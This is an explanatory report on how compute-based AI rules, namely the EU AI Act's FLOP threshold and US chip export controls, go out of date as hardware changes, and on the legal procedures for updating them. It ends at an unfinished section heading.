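# Mechanisms for updating compute rules as AI hardware changes

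## What a compute rule measures and how new hardware outdates it

Compute rules are laws and regulations that apply to artificial intelligence (AI) according to the amount of computing power behind it. Some attach duties to an AI model if its training took more than a certain number of arithmetic operations. Others restrict exports of a chip if it calculates faster than a certain speed. Each rule relies on a physical quantity and a numerical threshold. As chips get faster and their designs change, the threshold goes out of date, and sometimes the quantity does too. Governments can revise these rules in several ways, including through powers that a legislature delegates to an executive body, fast-track rulemaking, standing expert committees, scheduled reviews, and expiry dates. How well any of these can work depends on what has gone out of date.

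The unit of training compute is the FLOP, or floating-point operation. One FLOP is a single arithmetic step, such as a multiplication, on numbers with a fractional part. Training a large model takes so many FLOPs that the totals are written as powers of ten. For example, 10^25 is a one followed by twenty-five zeros.

Regulators chose computing power, or "compute", mostly for practical reasons. As Ansari (2026) explains in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, a large training run is hard to hide because it needs a physical facility and a great deal of electricity. Governments can also block the sale of advanced chips and count operations. However, regulators in the EU, the US and Britain all rely on developers' own figures for that count, with no independent technical check.

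The count also does not measure danger directly. Slaughter and May's *Long-awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline* quotes the European Commission calling training compute an "imperfect proxy for generality and capabilities", though the most appropriate one at present. Rosenthal-Larrea and Finn are more critical in *Beyond FLOPs*, noting that a FLOP count leaves out the quality of the training data and the training method, and that a developer who trains a small model on the outputs of a large one can get strong capabilities with a fraction of the operations. Yet they accept the need for some bright line, because a test with several qualitative criteria would leave developers unsure whether the law applied to them.

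### Rules on models and rules on chips

Rules on AI models count the total computation used in training. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has high-impact capabilities once its training passes 10^25 FLOP. California's frontier-AI law, in force since January 2026, starts at 10^26 FLOP, and New York's, which takes effect in January 2027, combines 10^26 FLOP with a training cost above $100 million. Rules on chips are based instead on the properties of the individual chip, above all its speed. The most important chip rules come from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that writes and enforces export controls on goods with both civilian and military uses.

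Simple arithmetic connects the two. In its guidelines on general-purpose models, the European Commission (2025) gives developers this formula for estimating a training run from the hardware:

C = N × L × H × U

A run's total compute, in FLOP, is the number of chips multiplied by the running time in seconds, the peak speed of one chip and the share of that peak the run achieves. For Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, the Commission uses a peak speed of 989 trillion operations per second and a share of 50%. On those figures, 10,000 H100s pass 10^25 FLOP in about 23 days. The same number of chips twice as fast would take under 12 days.

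An export control restricts the number of chips (N) and the performance of each chip (H), while the AI Act's threshold applies to total training compute (C). A developer who can buy only slower chips may still reach the same C by using more of them or running them longer, so a chip control makes a large training run more expensive and delays it but doesn't cap its compute.

### The chip formulas, worked

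The US measure of a chip's speed is total processing performance, or TPP. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2023) defines it this way:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the operation

Where a chip has several processing units, the exporter adds up their TPPs. MacTOPS is the theoretical peak rate, in trillions per second, of multiply-accumulate steps, in which the chip multiplies two numbers and adds a third. These steps make up most of a neural network's computation. The formula multiplies by 2 because industry datasheets count each step as two operations, so a datasheet figure already includes this doubling. The bit length is the number of binary digits in the longer of the two numbers being multiplied.

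Introl's *BIS Reverses Course* lists the Nvidia H200, a later chip than the H100, at 989.5 trillion 16-bit operations per second. That is 494.75 MacTOPS, which gives a score of 2 × 494.75 × 16 = 15,832, almost the same as the H100's 15,824. Because the formula multiplies by bit length, a chipmaker gains nothing by quoting speed in a different number format. In BIS's example, a chip that performs 600 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers and one that performs 300 trillion on 16-bit numbers both score 4,800.

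That 4,800 was the main limit in the 2023 rule. BIS added a second measure to it:

Performance density = TPP ÷ applicable die area

The applicable die area is the area, in square millimetres, of the chip's logic dies that have non-planar transistors, which rise above the silicon surface and are used in leading-edge manufacturing. A chip with a TPP of at least 1,600 falls under the strictest tier if its density is at least 5.92, even when its TPP is below 4,800. A second tier covers somewhat weaker chips on less strict terms.

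If an H200 has 800 square millimetres of such logic, its density is 15,832 ÷ 800, or 19.8. If the maker cuts the design into four equal chips and sells them separately, each has a TPP of 3,958, under 4,800, but it also has a quarter of the area, so its density is still 19.8 and the control still applies. BIS added density to stop buyers from assembling many small chips into the equal of a restricted one. But if the maker cuts the design into ten, each chip has a TPP of 1,583, just below the floor of 1,600, and escapes both tiers. The buyer then has to make ten chips work as one, a drawback whose size depends on how good the connections between chips have become.

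### The four parts of a rule

Every compute rule has four parts that can be changed separately: the quantity it measures, the number it sets, the items it covers, and the legal instrument that defines the other three. The table shows these parts for one rule of each kind.

| Part | AI Act, presumption of systemic risk | US chip control, 2023 version | What outdates it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantity | Total operations in training | TPP and performance density | A new bottleneck, or hardware without countable operations |
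| Number | 10^25 FLOP | TPP of 4,800, or of 1,600 with a density of 5.92 | Faster chips |
| Items covered | General-purpose AI models | Integrated circuits with "digital processing units" | Designs outside the category |
| Legal instrument | An EU regulation, with Commission guidelines on counting | An interim final rule, which BIS issues before it has dealt with public comments | Nothing in the hardware, but it governs how fast the other parts can change |

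Fixed compute limits become outdated as chips get faster. Ansari estimates that training compute for leading models doubles about every six months, or sixteenfold in two years. At that rate, two years after lawmakers set a threshold just below the frontier, it will cover models trained with a sixteenth of the leaders' compute. Fixed chip limits similarly come to cover ordinary products. BIS partly addressed this in 2023 by exempting chips with a total processing performance below 4,800 that are neither designed nor marketed for data centres. Changing the number is the easiest fix, since exporters and developers can keep using the calculations they already know.

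A new bottleneck outdates a compute rule more seriously, because the rule then counts something that no longer limits performance. *Memory in Integrated Photonic Neural Networks*, a 2026 review, estimates that server computing speed grows roughly threefold every two years, while bandwidth grows 1.6-fold for main memory (DRAM) and 1.4-fold for the links between chips. Over six years, those rates compound to 27-fold, 4-fold and under 3-fold. A processor that waits for data runs below its peak speed, but TPP records only the peak. An older American measure of supercomputers failed in a similar way. The Federal Register's *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006) reports that an interagency group found it "unable to keep up" with computer architecture.

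The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has since brought memory into its chip rules. Under its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), BIS considers licences for exports to China and Macau case by case if a chip has a TPP below 21,000 and a total DRAM bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second, provided that the exporter meets further conditions. The H200, with a bandwidth of 4,800 gigabytes per second, passes both tests. But the new measure covers only the bandwidth between the chip and its DRAM, as the law firm Pillsbury explains. *Governance at the Edge of Architecture* (Kashif, Hameed and Iqbal, 2026) describes cards carrying IBM's NorthPole chip, which keeps its data in memory on the processor itself and reads it at 13,000 gigabytes per second, none of which counts as DRAM bandwidth. The gap matters less than that speed suggests, because each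 card holds only 192 megabytes and the test described in the paper used sixteen cards to run a model of 3 billion parameters, which is small by current standards.

Rules based on a model's training compute also miss some sources of capability. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) finds that none of the threshold regimes it surveys addresses inference, the computing that a model uses when it answers. Developers can now get more capability out of a model by letting it reason for longer or try many times, which adds nothing to its training compute.

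The legal instrument determines who can update a compute rule. In the US, one agency writes the formula, the threshold and the list of items, and can revise them together. In the EU, the Act itself defines a floating-point operation and sets the threshold, while the instructions for counting are in guidelines that the Commission can amend or withdraw. More than one instrument can also use the same quantity. EMSNow's *A Mixed Bag of Chips* describes a 25 percent US import tariff on chips with a TPP between 14,000 and 17,500 that also meet a condition on DRAM bandwidth.

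### A chip with no bit length

Some hardware raises the more basic problem of what to count as an operation. A conventional chip stores numbers as bits and multiplies them in logic circuits. An analog in-memory chip stores each weight, a number the model learns in training, as a physical property of a memory cell, such as how easily current passes through it. The chip applies the input as a voltage, and the current that comes out is the product. Currents that meet on a shared wire add up. Photonic versions do the same with light. *Emerging Non-Volatile Opto-electronic Resistive Memories for Next-Generation Photonic Integrated Circuits* (2026) describes cells with continuously tunable weights, which have no fixed number of digits.

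An imaginary accelerator has 400 arrays, each a grid of 1,000 by 1,000 such cells, and reads every array a million times per second. If every cell performs one multiply-accumulate per reading, the chip performs 400 trillion per second. Its TPP is 2 × 400, or 800, times the bit length. BIS defines the bit length by the inputs to the multiplication, but here the inputs are a voltage and a conductance, which have no bit length.

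Somebody has to choose a substitute bit length, and the choice decides whether the chip needs a licence. The circuits that turn digital inputs into voltages may accept 8-bit numbers, which gives a TPP of 6,400, above the limit of 4,800. If the developer trained the weights as 16-bit numbers before writing them into the cells, one could even argue for 12,800. But electrical noise may leave only sixteen distinguishable levels in each cell, which amounts to 4 bits and a TPP of 3,200. A maker who wants to export will presumably argue for 4 bits, because that puts the chip below the limit.

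At 3,200, the outcome depends on density. If the maker builds the chip on an older process with flat transistors, its applicable die area is zero, and the 2023 definition does not say how to calculate density when the divisor is zero. It is also unclear whether the control covers the chip at all, because the entry applies to circuits with "digital processing units", while a note to the entry lists in-memory processors among its examples.

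The rate of operations can also vary with the workload. *System-Level Performance Modeling of Photonic In-Memory Computing* (Arockiaraj, Wijeratne and colleagues, 2026) models one small photonic array and reports between 0.9 and 1.5 trillion operations per second, depending on the scientific problem. BIS avoids this difficulty by using the theoretical peak rate and assuming that it is the highest figure the manufacturer advertises. This makes the rule easy to apply, but ties it to a claim that may have little to do with the rate an analog chip can sustain.

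Kashif and colleagues conclude that compute thresholds are "inapplicable" to neuromorphic hardware, chips modelled on the brain that calculate only when a signal arrives. That conclusion seems too strong. In the test they describe, the NorthPole chip works on 4-bit integers, which have a bit length, so TPP applies to it. Their objection is stronger for chips that communicate in spikes, or that compute with voltages or light.

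The definition in the EU's AI Act covers operations "involving floating-point numbers" (European Commission, *Article 3*), so on a literal reading a training run done entirely in integers would contain no such operations. The 2023 US executive order, since rescinded, avoided this problem by counting "integer or floating-point operations", as quoted by the forum user academia_hack in *What's with floating point operations and AI regulations?*.

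The Commission's guidelines help only in part. They tell developers to count all operations equally, whatever the floating-point precision, whereas the American practice is to weight operations by bit length. They also allow developers to estimate the total from the model's design alone. For many large language models, the total is about six times the number of parameters times the number of training tokens (the word fragments a model reads), so a model with 3.8 billion parameters trained on 3.3 trillion tokens takes about 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP. A developer could use this formula for a model trained on analog hardware, since it doesn't depend on the chip. The Commission or a court would have to decide whether the result counts as floating-point operations under the Act.

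### Testing whether a rule kept pace

Two dates and a judgement are enough to compare procedures for updating compute rules. The first date is when a new chip or design went on sale or into service, since a laboratory demonstration may come years earlier and never lead to a product. The second is when the new rule took legal effect, since proposals and consultations are not binding. The judgement is whether the new rule covered the hardware that had made the old one obsolete.

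How quickly BIS updates a rule would be a misleading measure on its own. Suppose that the imaginary analog chip went on sale, its maker successfully argued for 4 bits, and BIS responded within a month by lowering the TPP limit from 4,800 to 4,000. The response would be fast, but the chip, at 3,200, would still be below the limit. Lowering the limit to 3,000 would catch the chip, but also many ordinary chips that nobody had meant to control. BIS needed to change only the definition of bit length.

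## How the EU can change the AI Act's compute threshold

The European Commission, the EU's executive, can change the number in the AI Act's compute threshold without a new law. It would do this through a delegated act, a measure that amends non-essential parts of a law and that either the European Parliament or the Council, the body of member-state governments, can veto. The Commission has had this power since August 2024 and had not used it by late July 2026. Only Parliament and the Council can change the Act's definition of a floating-point operation.

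### The wording of Article 51

Article 51 determines which general-purpose AI models, meaning those that can perform a wide range of tasks, count as posing "systemic risk". Developers of systemic-risk models have extra duties. According to the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act*, a set of questions and answers from early 2025, they must notify the Commission, evaluate the model, assess and reduce its risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure.

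Under Article 51 of the AI Act, a general-purpose AI model is classified as having systemic risk if technical tests show that it has high-impact capabilities, or if the Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent. Under paragraph 2, a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP is presumed to have high-impact capabilities.

A developer can apply the compute threshold before the model exists, because planning a large training run includes deciding early how much compute to set aside. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of passing the threshold or learning that the model will pass it. Benchmark scores are available only after training, so replacing the FLOP count with a better measure of capability would delay notice unless that measure also worked in advance.

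Under Article 51(3), as worded on the European Commission's *Article 51* page, the Commission "shall" adopt delegated acts to amend the thresholds in light of technological developments, such as algorithmic improvements or increased hardware efficiency. This duty applies only "when necessary" for the thresholds to reflect the state of the art. The paragraph sets no deadline and specifies no measurement that would oblige the Commission to begin.

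Article 51(3) sets no deadline for the Commission to act. LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) explains that when a law gives no date, the Commission may choose its own timing. EU lawmakers can impose a firmer duty, as they did in 2026 when they added Article 2(13) to the same Act. That article requires the Commission to adopt delegated acts on overlaps with product-safety law by 2 August 2027.

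The two examples in paragraph 3 can require opposite changes to the threshold. Suppose the most capable model one year took 4 × 10^26 FLOP to train. A year later, better algorithms let a developer reach the same capabilities with 10^26, so a threshold meant to catch those capabilities would have to fall to a quarter of its old level. Meanwhile, faster chips let the leading developers train with 2 × 10^27, so a threshold meant to catch only the leaders would have to rise fivefold. The aim of reflecting the state of the art favours following the leaders. The European Commission also reads it that way, describing an update as a way to keep singling out the most advanced models.

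This reading fits poorly with one of the Commission's own examples of systemic risk, a model that makes chemical or biological weapons easier to develop. Such a model doesn't become safer because a competitor has trained a larger one. The Commission replies that society may adapt to more capable models, but nobody can establish whether it will from chip speeds or FLOP totals. Deciding that an update is "necessary" therefore requires judging risk as well as measuring hardware.

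### From draft to law under Article 97

Article 97 governs the procedure. The table is based on the article's current text, as given in *Delegation of Power and Committee Procedure*, part of an online edition of the Act by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on AI risk.

| Stage | Who acts | Length |
|---|---|---|
| Drafting and consultation | The Commission, with experts whom each member state names | No limit |
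| Notification | The Commission, to Parliament and the Council at the same time | As soon as it adopts the act |
| Scrutiny | Parliament and the Council | Three months, or six if either extends the period; shorter if both say early that they will not object |

Parliament and the Council can each block the delegated act alone, but neither can amend it under Article 97. If either objects to the new threshold, the Commission has to submit another draft.

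Only the scrutiny stage has a set length, so any estimate of the total time depends on an assumption about drafting. The Commission would probably need at least three months to choose a number, consult experts from 27 governments and write the legal text. Nine months is closer to its record so far, since more than eight months passed between the first report of its plans, in July 2025, and a report in April 2026 that it had still not committed to an update. The whole process would therefore take six months with three months each of drafting and scrutiny, or fifteen months with nine months of drafting and the full six of scrutiny.

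Training runs keep growing while the Commission changes the threshold. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, estimates in *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) that training compute grows 4.6-fold a year. At that rate, the largest run grows 2.1-fold in six months and 6.7-fold in fifteen. If the Commission began drafting with a threshold equal to half the largest run at the time, that threshold would equal 23 percent of the largest run after six months and 7 percent after fifteen. The Commission could instead choose the number it expects to need on the day the change takes effect, but it would then have to defend a forecast rather than a measurement to Parliament and the member states.

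Ordinary legislation is not always slower than a delegated act. The Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus on AI, a package of amendments to the AI Act, in November 2025. According to the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the official text of that package, Parliament adopted its position on 16 June 2026 and the Council its decision on 29 June. The regulation took effect on 27 July, about eight months after the proposal and well within the range estimated here for a delegated act. This example makes ordinary legislation look faster than it usually is, because lawmakers were trying to finish before August 2026, when many of the Act's rules on high-risk AI systems would otherwise have applied. The AI Act took three years from proposal to publication.

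The Commission's power to change the threshold also has a limited term of five years from 1 August 2024. The Commission must report on its use of the power at least nine months before the term ends, which means by about the start of November 2028. The power then renews automatically for another five years unless Parliament or the Council opposes the renewal at least three months before the term ends. Renewal does not itself change the threshold. Either institution can also revoke the power at any time, but earlier delegated acts stay in force.

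### What a delegated act can change

Article 51(3) plainly allows the European Commission to replace 10^25 with a different number. It probably also allows new tests alongside the FLOP count, because it covers benchmarks and indicators as well as thresholds. The Commission has said that it could adjust the value, introduce additional thresholds, or do both. Recital 111, one of the explanatory paragraphs in the Act's preamble, also supports this reading. Under that recital, thresholds could take account of how a developer will place a model on the market or how many users it may affect, neither of which is a count of operations.

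Dropping the FLOP count altogether would be harder. Article 290 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union allows delegated acts to supplement or amend only the non-essential elements of a law. Only Parliament and the Council can change the essential ones. A delegated act could therefore replace FLOP only if the choice of unit is non-essential.

There is a reasonable argument that replacing the FLOP count with a better indicator would leave the lawmakers' choice intact, because they chose to regulate models with high-impact capabilities and the FLOP count is only evidence that a model has them. Criticism of the FLOP count strengthens this argument. CERRE (2025), a Brussels think tank on regulation, observes that the compute thresholds depart from the technological neutrality on which lawmakers originally built the Act, and it doubts that training compute is a sufficient or even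 a necessary criterion of a model's risk. The Act's wording also gives the argument some support. Paragraph 3 refers to the thresholds in paragraphs 1 and 2, but paragraph 1 contains no number, so "thresholds" can hardly mean the FLOP figure alone.

The Commission has the power to amend the thresholds, but the unit, floating point operations, is part of the sentence in paragraph 2 that creates the presumption. Changing the unit would also shift the burden among companies. If the Commission set the threshold in euros, for example, a developer that pays more for its chips would reach it with less compute than one that buys them cheaply. Annex XIII, which lists the criteria for designating individual models, covers training compute "measured in floating point operations or indicated by a combination of other variables", such as cost, time and energy. Lawmakers left these alternatives out of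 paragraph 2, and a court would probably treat the difference as deliberate.

The argument against fully replacing the FLOP threshold seems stronger. The Commission could add a benchmark or a user count alongside it with little legal risk, but a delegated act that removed it would invite a court challenge. No court has decided the question because the Commission has not adopted an act that could be challenged.

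The Commission cannot change the definition of a FLOP by delegated act. Article 97 lists every provision that it can amend or supplement this way, and the list does not include Article 3, which contains the Act's definitions. If developers switched to training with integer arithmetic or analog chips, the Commission could lower the threshold or add another one, but it could not rewrite "involving floating-point numbers" to cover the new hardware. Parliament and the Council could have changed that wording when they amended Article 3 in 2026, but they did not. They changed the definition of "safety component" and added definitions for smaller companies, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which reproduces the amending regulation.

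The Commission has some freedom to change how developers count operations through its guidelines, which neither Parliament nor the Council can veto. The guidelines count all operations equally. Suppose the Commission instead told developers to weight them by bit length, with a 16-bit operation counting as one and an 8-bit operation as half. A developer that trained a model with 1.6 × 10^25 operations on 8-bit numbers would then report 8 × 10^24 and fall below the threshold. This would change which models the Act covers without changing the number in the Act. This route is quick but legally weaker, because guidelines only interpret the Act and a court can reject the interpretation.

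The European Commission says that the Act's code of practice, which helps developers show that they comply with the Act, should not update the criteria or thresholds for systemic risk. It leaves those updates to instruments such as delegated acts. Independent experts drafted the code with about a thousand participants from industry, government and elsewhere, so using it to change the threshold would have given companies a say in which of them have extra duties.

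### Designating a model below the threshold

Under Article 51(1)(b), the Commission can designate an individual model below the compute threshold as posing systemic risk, either on its own initiative or after an alert from the Act's scientific panel of independent experts. It must judge the model against the criteria in Annex XIII. The list in the annex, as reproduced by the Future of Life Institute, begins with the number of parameters, the quality or size of the training data, the training compute, and the kinds of input and output the model handles. Recital 111, as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, adds the number of business and end users, the model's autonomy and scalability, and the tools it can use. Under the recital, the developer of a designated model can ask for a reassessment.

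These criteria cover some capabilities that a count of training compute misses. A model of modest size can become much more useful, and more dangerous, once it can run software or search the web by itself. The European Commission says in its guidance on AI agents (programs that carry out tasks with little supervision) that a model's autonomy or use of tools can be decisive for designation.

Designation is also the Act's best way to cover models trained on hardware that performs no countable operations. If a developer trained a powerful model on analog chips and claimed that it had used no floating-point operations, the Commission could still designate the model based on its test results or number of users. Substitutes for compute, such as energy use, training time and cost, would be of limited help because they also depend on the hardware. If the analog chips used a tenth of the electricity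 of conventional chips for the same work, an estimate based on energy use would understate the equivalent compute by a factor of ten. Training time cannot be converted without the number of chips, and the cost of a given amount of compute falls as chips improve. The Commission would need to know what kind of hardware the developer had used before it could convert any of these figures into an estimate of compute.

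The drawback is that designation works one model at a time. The Commission has to learn about the model, gather evidence and make a decision it can defend, whereas a developer who passes the FLOP threshold has to notify the Commission. A few designations a year could make up for small errors in the threshold, but they could not replace a threshold that had stopped working, especially if many developers moved to the new hardware at once.

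Article 97 also refers to a delegated power under Article 52(4), which allows the Commission to update the Annex XIII criteria. The Commission could use this power to introduce a new measure of compute, which would meet less legal resistance in a list of factors than in the presumption. It does not seem to be in a hurry to use the power. Bertuzzi (2026), in *EU Commission sets out priorities for AI Act implementation*, reported from an internal document that the Commission had given the designation criteria lower priority for 2026.

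### How many models are over the line

Epoch AI has identified 33 publicly known models whose developers probably used at least 10^25 FLOP to train them. It lists another 22 that it believes are below the threshold but cannot rule out. The newest models in the count date from around mid-2025, so the total must now be considerably higher.

The threshold of 10^25 FLOP has fallen relative to the compute used to train leading models. GPT-4, the best-known model on the market while lawmakers were negotiating the threshold in 2023, took an estimated 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP, about twice the threshold. Grok-3, which the American company xAI released in February 2025, took an estimated 4.6 × 10^26 FLOP, about 46 times the threshold.

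Many of these figures are rough. Where a developer has published too little, Epoch AI infers the training compute from the model's benchmark scores. When it tested this method on models with known totals, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. In one test, the method put Qwen-2.5 72B at 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP, above the 10^25 threshold, when the true figure was 7.9 × 10^24. Errors of this size matter because many models are close to the threshold. Epoch AI gives numerical estimates for 25 of the 33 models, and twelve of those estimates are no higher than 2.2 × 10^25. An outsider checking whether developers had notified the Commission of every model they should would struggle with about half the list.

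Raising the threshold to 10^26 would exclude 23 of the 25 models with numerical estimates, leaving only Grok-3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4. The excluded models would include both of those listed from the French company Mistral, estimated at 1.1 and 2.1 × 10^25.

Raising the threshold to 10^26 FLOP would reduce the number of covered models only temporarily. In its 2025 projection, Epoch AI expected about 30 notable models above 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2027, with a range from 10 to 80 depending on investment and on how many companies compete. Its central estimate for 2030 is 235. A threshold of 10^26 would thus cover about as many models at the start of 2027 as 10^25 covered in the middle of 2025. The two counts are not strictly comparable, since the projection includes only models that meet Epoch AI's criteria for notability. But the growth rate of 4.6-fold a year gives a similar result,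 since a tenfold rise takes eighteen months at that rate. If the Commission fixed the number at the start of a procedure lasting between six and fifteen months, between a third and five-sixths of those eighteen months would pass before the act took effect.

### The debate in Brussels

The Commission's plans became public shortly before the duties on general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in the MLex article *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* that the Commission would brief member states on 18 September at a meeting of the European AI Board, a body of national representatives. France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to reduce the burden on their own companies. Experts including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio also supported a revision and wanted the Commission to add a rebuttal mechanism.

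A rebuttal mechanism would let a developer above the threshold show that its model lacks the capabilities the Act presumes. Article 52 already allows a developer to argue, when it notifies the Commission, that its model exceptionally poses no systemic risk, so the proposal presumably meant something easier to use. An outdated threshold would then do less harm, because the Commission could exempt harmless models case by case while it prepared a new one. However, the Commission would have to spend time on every rebuttal, and the number of models is growing quickly. Epoch AI concludes that a regulator with a fixed threshold must either cope with a large number of models or raise the threshold.

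The French and German argument has a legal weakness. Article 51(3) ties amendments to technological developments and the state of the art, and the burden on European companies is neither. The growth in training compute gives the Commission enough reason to raise the threshold anyway, but that doesn't mean it should choose the level that best suits Mistral. Parliament could veto a threshold it thought too generous.

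Bertuzzi (2025) reports in *AI model developers see EU rules become clearer with scientific studies* that the Joint Research Centre (2025), the Commission's research arm, released six outside studies in October 2025, which included proposals for new thresholds. By the autumn, the Commission therefore had political support for a change and technical work to draw on. The internal document on its priorities for 2026 followed in February. According to LexisNexis, the priorities include a review of the compute threshold and procedural rules for enforcement against developers of general-purpose models.

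In April 2026, Bertuzzi wrote in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that the Commission had still not committed to updating the threshold, although experts and governments had urged it to, and that tens of models would probably pass it in the following months. Bertuzzi saw a conflict between adapting the rules and keeping them predictable. Predictability matters to a developer planning a training run many months ahead, and a company that has just paid for compliance may resent a change that excuses its competitors. But these are better reasons to announce changes early than to leave the threshold alone. An outdated threshold also creates uncertainty, because developers who expect an update don't know whether to prepare for the duties it triggers.

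Parliament and the Council could have settled the threshold question themselves in the Digital Omnibus. In July 2025 the Commission had preferred to keep the threshold out of its wider reform of EU digital rules, and the final regulation left Article 51 and Annex XIII unchanged. It amended Article 97 only to add two delegated powers, with a separate five-year term from 27 July 2026. It did not change the term of the Commission's power to amend the threshold, or the three-month veto period.

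One of the Commission's new powers is defined more precisely than its power over the compute threshold. Article 30(2) lets it amend Annex XIV, a list of types of AI system that helps authorities define what each testing body is competent to assess. The Commission may add an entry, withdraw one, or move one between categories, in light of technical progress. If Article 51(3) had similarly stated whether the Commission may change the threshold's unit as well as its number, that would have removed most of the doubt about replacing FLOP.

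The Commission's power to enforce the duties on general-purpose models began on 2 August 2026, according to the European Parliament's timeline of the law, *AI Act* (2025). The threshold was still 10^25 FLOP, so a developer whose model took 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP to train, about half of GPT-4's total, had the same duty to notify the Commission and assess systemic risks as one whose model took a hundred times as much.

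## How US law identifies emerging technologies for export control

Section 1758 of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (ECRA), the statute that gives BIS most of its authority, sets out a procedure for identifying technologies that belong on a control list but are not yet on one. The procedure produced its first controls almost two years after the Act passed and others after more than six. BIS did not use it for the AI chip controls of October 2022, but did use it to write two controls on computing hardware before that hardware was common.

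*New U.S. Law Addresses Control of Emerging Technologies*, an article from the optics society SPIE, traces the section to a compromise. A bill would have let the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), which screens foreign purchases of American companies for security risks, also review technology going abroad. Christopher Padilla, an IBM vice president, told a Senate hearing in January 2018 that this would duplicate export controls and overwhelm the committee with cases. Congress dropped the provision and gave the job to the export-control system.

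### The procedure in section 1758

Section 1758 requires the President to establish and lead a "regular, ongoing interagency process" with the Departments of Commerce, Defense, Energy and State. The agencies look for "emerging and foundational technologies" that are essential to national security and that the government's other lists of critical technologies do not cover. They must draw on public information, classified intelligence, CFIUS cases and the advice of BIS's advisory committees. They must also consider how far other countries have developed the technology, how a control would affect its development in the US, and whether a control would limit its spread abroad. The process must include a public comment period.

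The Secretary of Commerce must then impose "appropriate controls" on each technology the agencies identify. These can be interim measures, such as telling a company that it needs a licence. At a minimum, Commerce must require a licence to export the technology to any country under a US embargo, including an arms embargo such as the one on China. The Secretary of State must also propose the technology to the relevant multilateral regimes, which are groups of states that agree on common control lists. If a regime has not added the technology within three years, the responsible agency may decide whether national security justifies keeping the US control, which does not lapse automatically. Commerce reports to Congress at least every 180 days.

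Section 1758 sets no deadline for identifying technologies, and ECRA defines neither "emerging" nor "foundational". The section does not require anyone to revisit the technical limits in existing controls, and the check after three years is optional. It provides a way to add technologies, but BIS has to rely on its general powers to keep the limits current.

The section also fits finished hardware poorly. The Secretary need not require a licence when an American company sells a finished item that it generally makes available to its customers, such as a chip on general sale, along with the technology that goes with it. In export-control law, "technology" usually means information needed to develop, produce or use something, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) page *Emerging Technologies*, and Congress seems to have been thinking mainly of this kind of know-how. BIS has nevertheless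 applied the section to software, materials and toxins.

### What the procedure has produced

In November 2018, three months after ECRA became law, BIS asked the public which emerging technologies were essential to national security. The notice listed 45 sample technologies in 14 categories, including AI and biotechnology, and drew 246 responses. A second notice, in August 2020, asked how to define foundational technologies and drew 54 responses. *Unfinished Business* (Rafaelof 2021), a staff paper for the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, found that neither exercise had led to a finished list. BIS had published its first set of emerging technologies in June 2020, consisting of 24 items related to chemical and biological weapons. They came out of consultations with other governments and had no obvious connection to the 14 categories.

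Rafaelof argued that the missing list weakened the screening of foreign investment as well as export controls, because investors in a listed technology have to notify CFIUS. Foreigners put just over $17 billion into American AI startups in 2019 and 2020, according to the Center for Strategic and Emerging Technology, and a clear definition of sensitive AI would probably have forced some of those investors to file. How many is unknown, since it depends on how BIS would have defined the term. Rafaelof also argued, more convincingly, that companies could not prepare for controls on "foundational" technology when BIS had not said what the word meant.

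In May 2022, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) stopped distinguishing emerging from foundational technologies. *Commerce Control List* (2022), a proposed rule on four marine toxins, acknowledges that sorting technologies into the two categories had "sometimes delayed the imposition of controls". The same technology can be foundational for a company already selling an improved version and emerging for competitors still developing it. The toxins were also hard to classify, because they occur in nature but new methods had made them easier to synthesise and purify. Since ECRA attaches no legal consequence to the distinction, BIS decided to call everything it identified a "Section 1758 technology".

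Dropping the distinction removed one cause of delay, but perhaps not the main one. After that change, in September 2022, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2022) asked for comments on controlling peptide synthesisers, machines that assemble short protein chains and could be used to make toxins. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2023) proposed a control the following April. It issued the final control in *Implementation of Certain Australia Group Decisions* (2024) that December, 27 months after the first request for comments. The Australia Group is the multilateral regime for chemical and biological items.

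The table gives the time from ECRA's enactment on 13 August 2018 to five sets of controls. It omits several other rules on emerging technologies from before May 2022 that the Bureau of Industry and Security mentions.

| Technology | Rule published | Time since ECRA | International backing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 items related to chemical and biological weapons | June 2020 | 1 year 10 months | Consultations on multilateral controls |
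| Two semiconductor materials, chip-design software, a combustion technology for gas turbines | August 2022 | 4 years | Wassenaar Arrangement |
| Four marine toxins | January 2023 | 4 years 5 months | Australia Group |
| Quantum computers, advanced chip production and other items | September 2024 | 6 years 1 month | Matching controls in partner countries |
| Peptide synthesisers | December 2024 | 6 years 4 months | Australia Group |

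As the last column shows, every control in the table came with some form of international agreement, although a policy statement elsewhere in ECRA, reproduced in the U.S. Code, describes the identification of new technologies as "in addition to traditional efforts" to update the multilateral lists. BIS first proposed the marine toxins as a unilateral US control, but the Australia Group had agreed to them by the time the Federal Register published the final rule, *Implementation of Australia Group Decisions From 2021 and 2022 Virtual Meetings* (2023). The public calls for ideas seem to have mattered less. BIS noted in its toxins proposal that none of the 2018 biotechnology comments had specifically addressed controls on marine toxins.

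The peptide control appears to be the latest that clearly traces back to section 1758. BIS has continued to issue controls as interim final rules, including *Controls on Certain Laboratory Equipment and Related Technology* (2025), on biotechnology tools, and *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), on foreign data centres that sell computing power to Chinese companies. Congress had not amended section 1758 by April 2026, according to the U.S. Code's *Requirements to identify and control the export of emerging and foundational technologies*.

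### Design software for the next transistor

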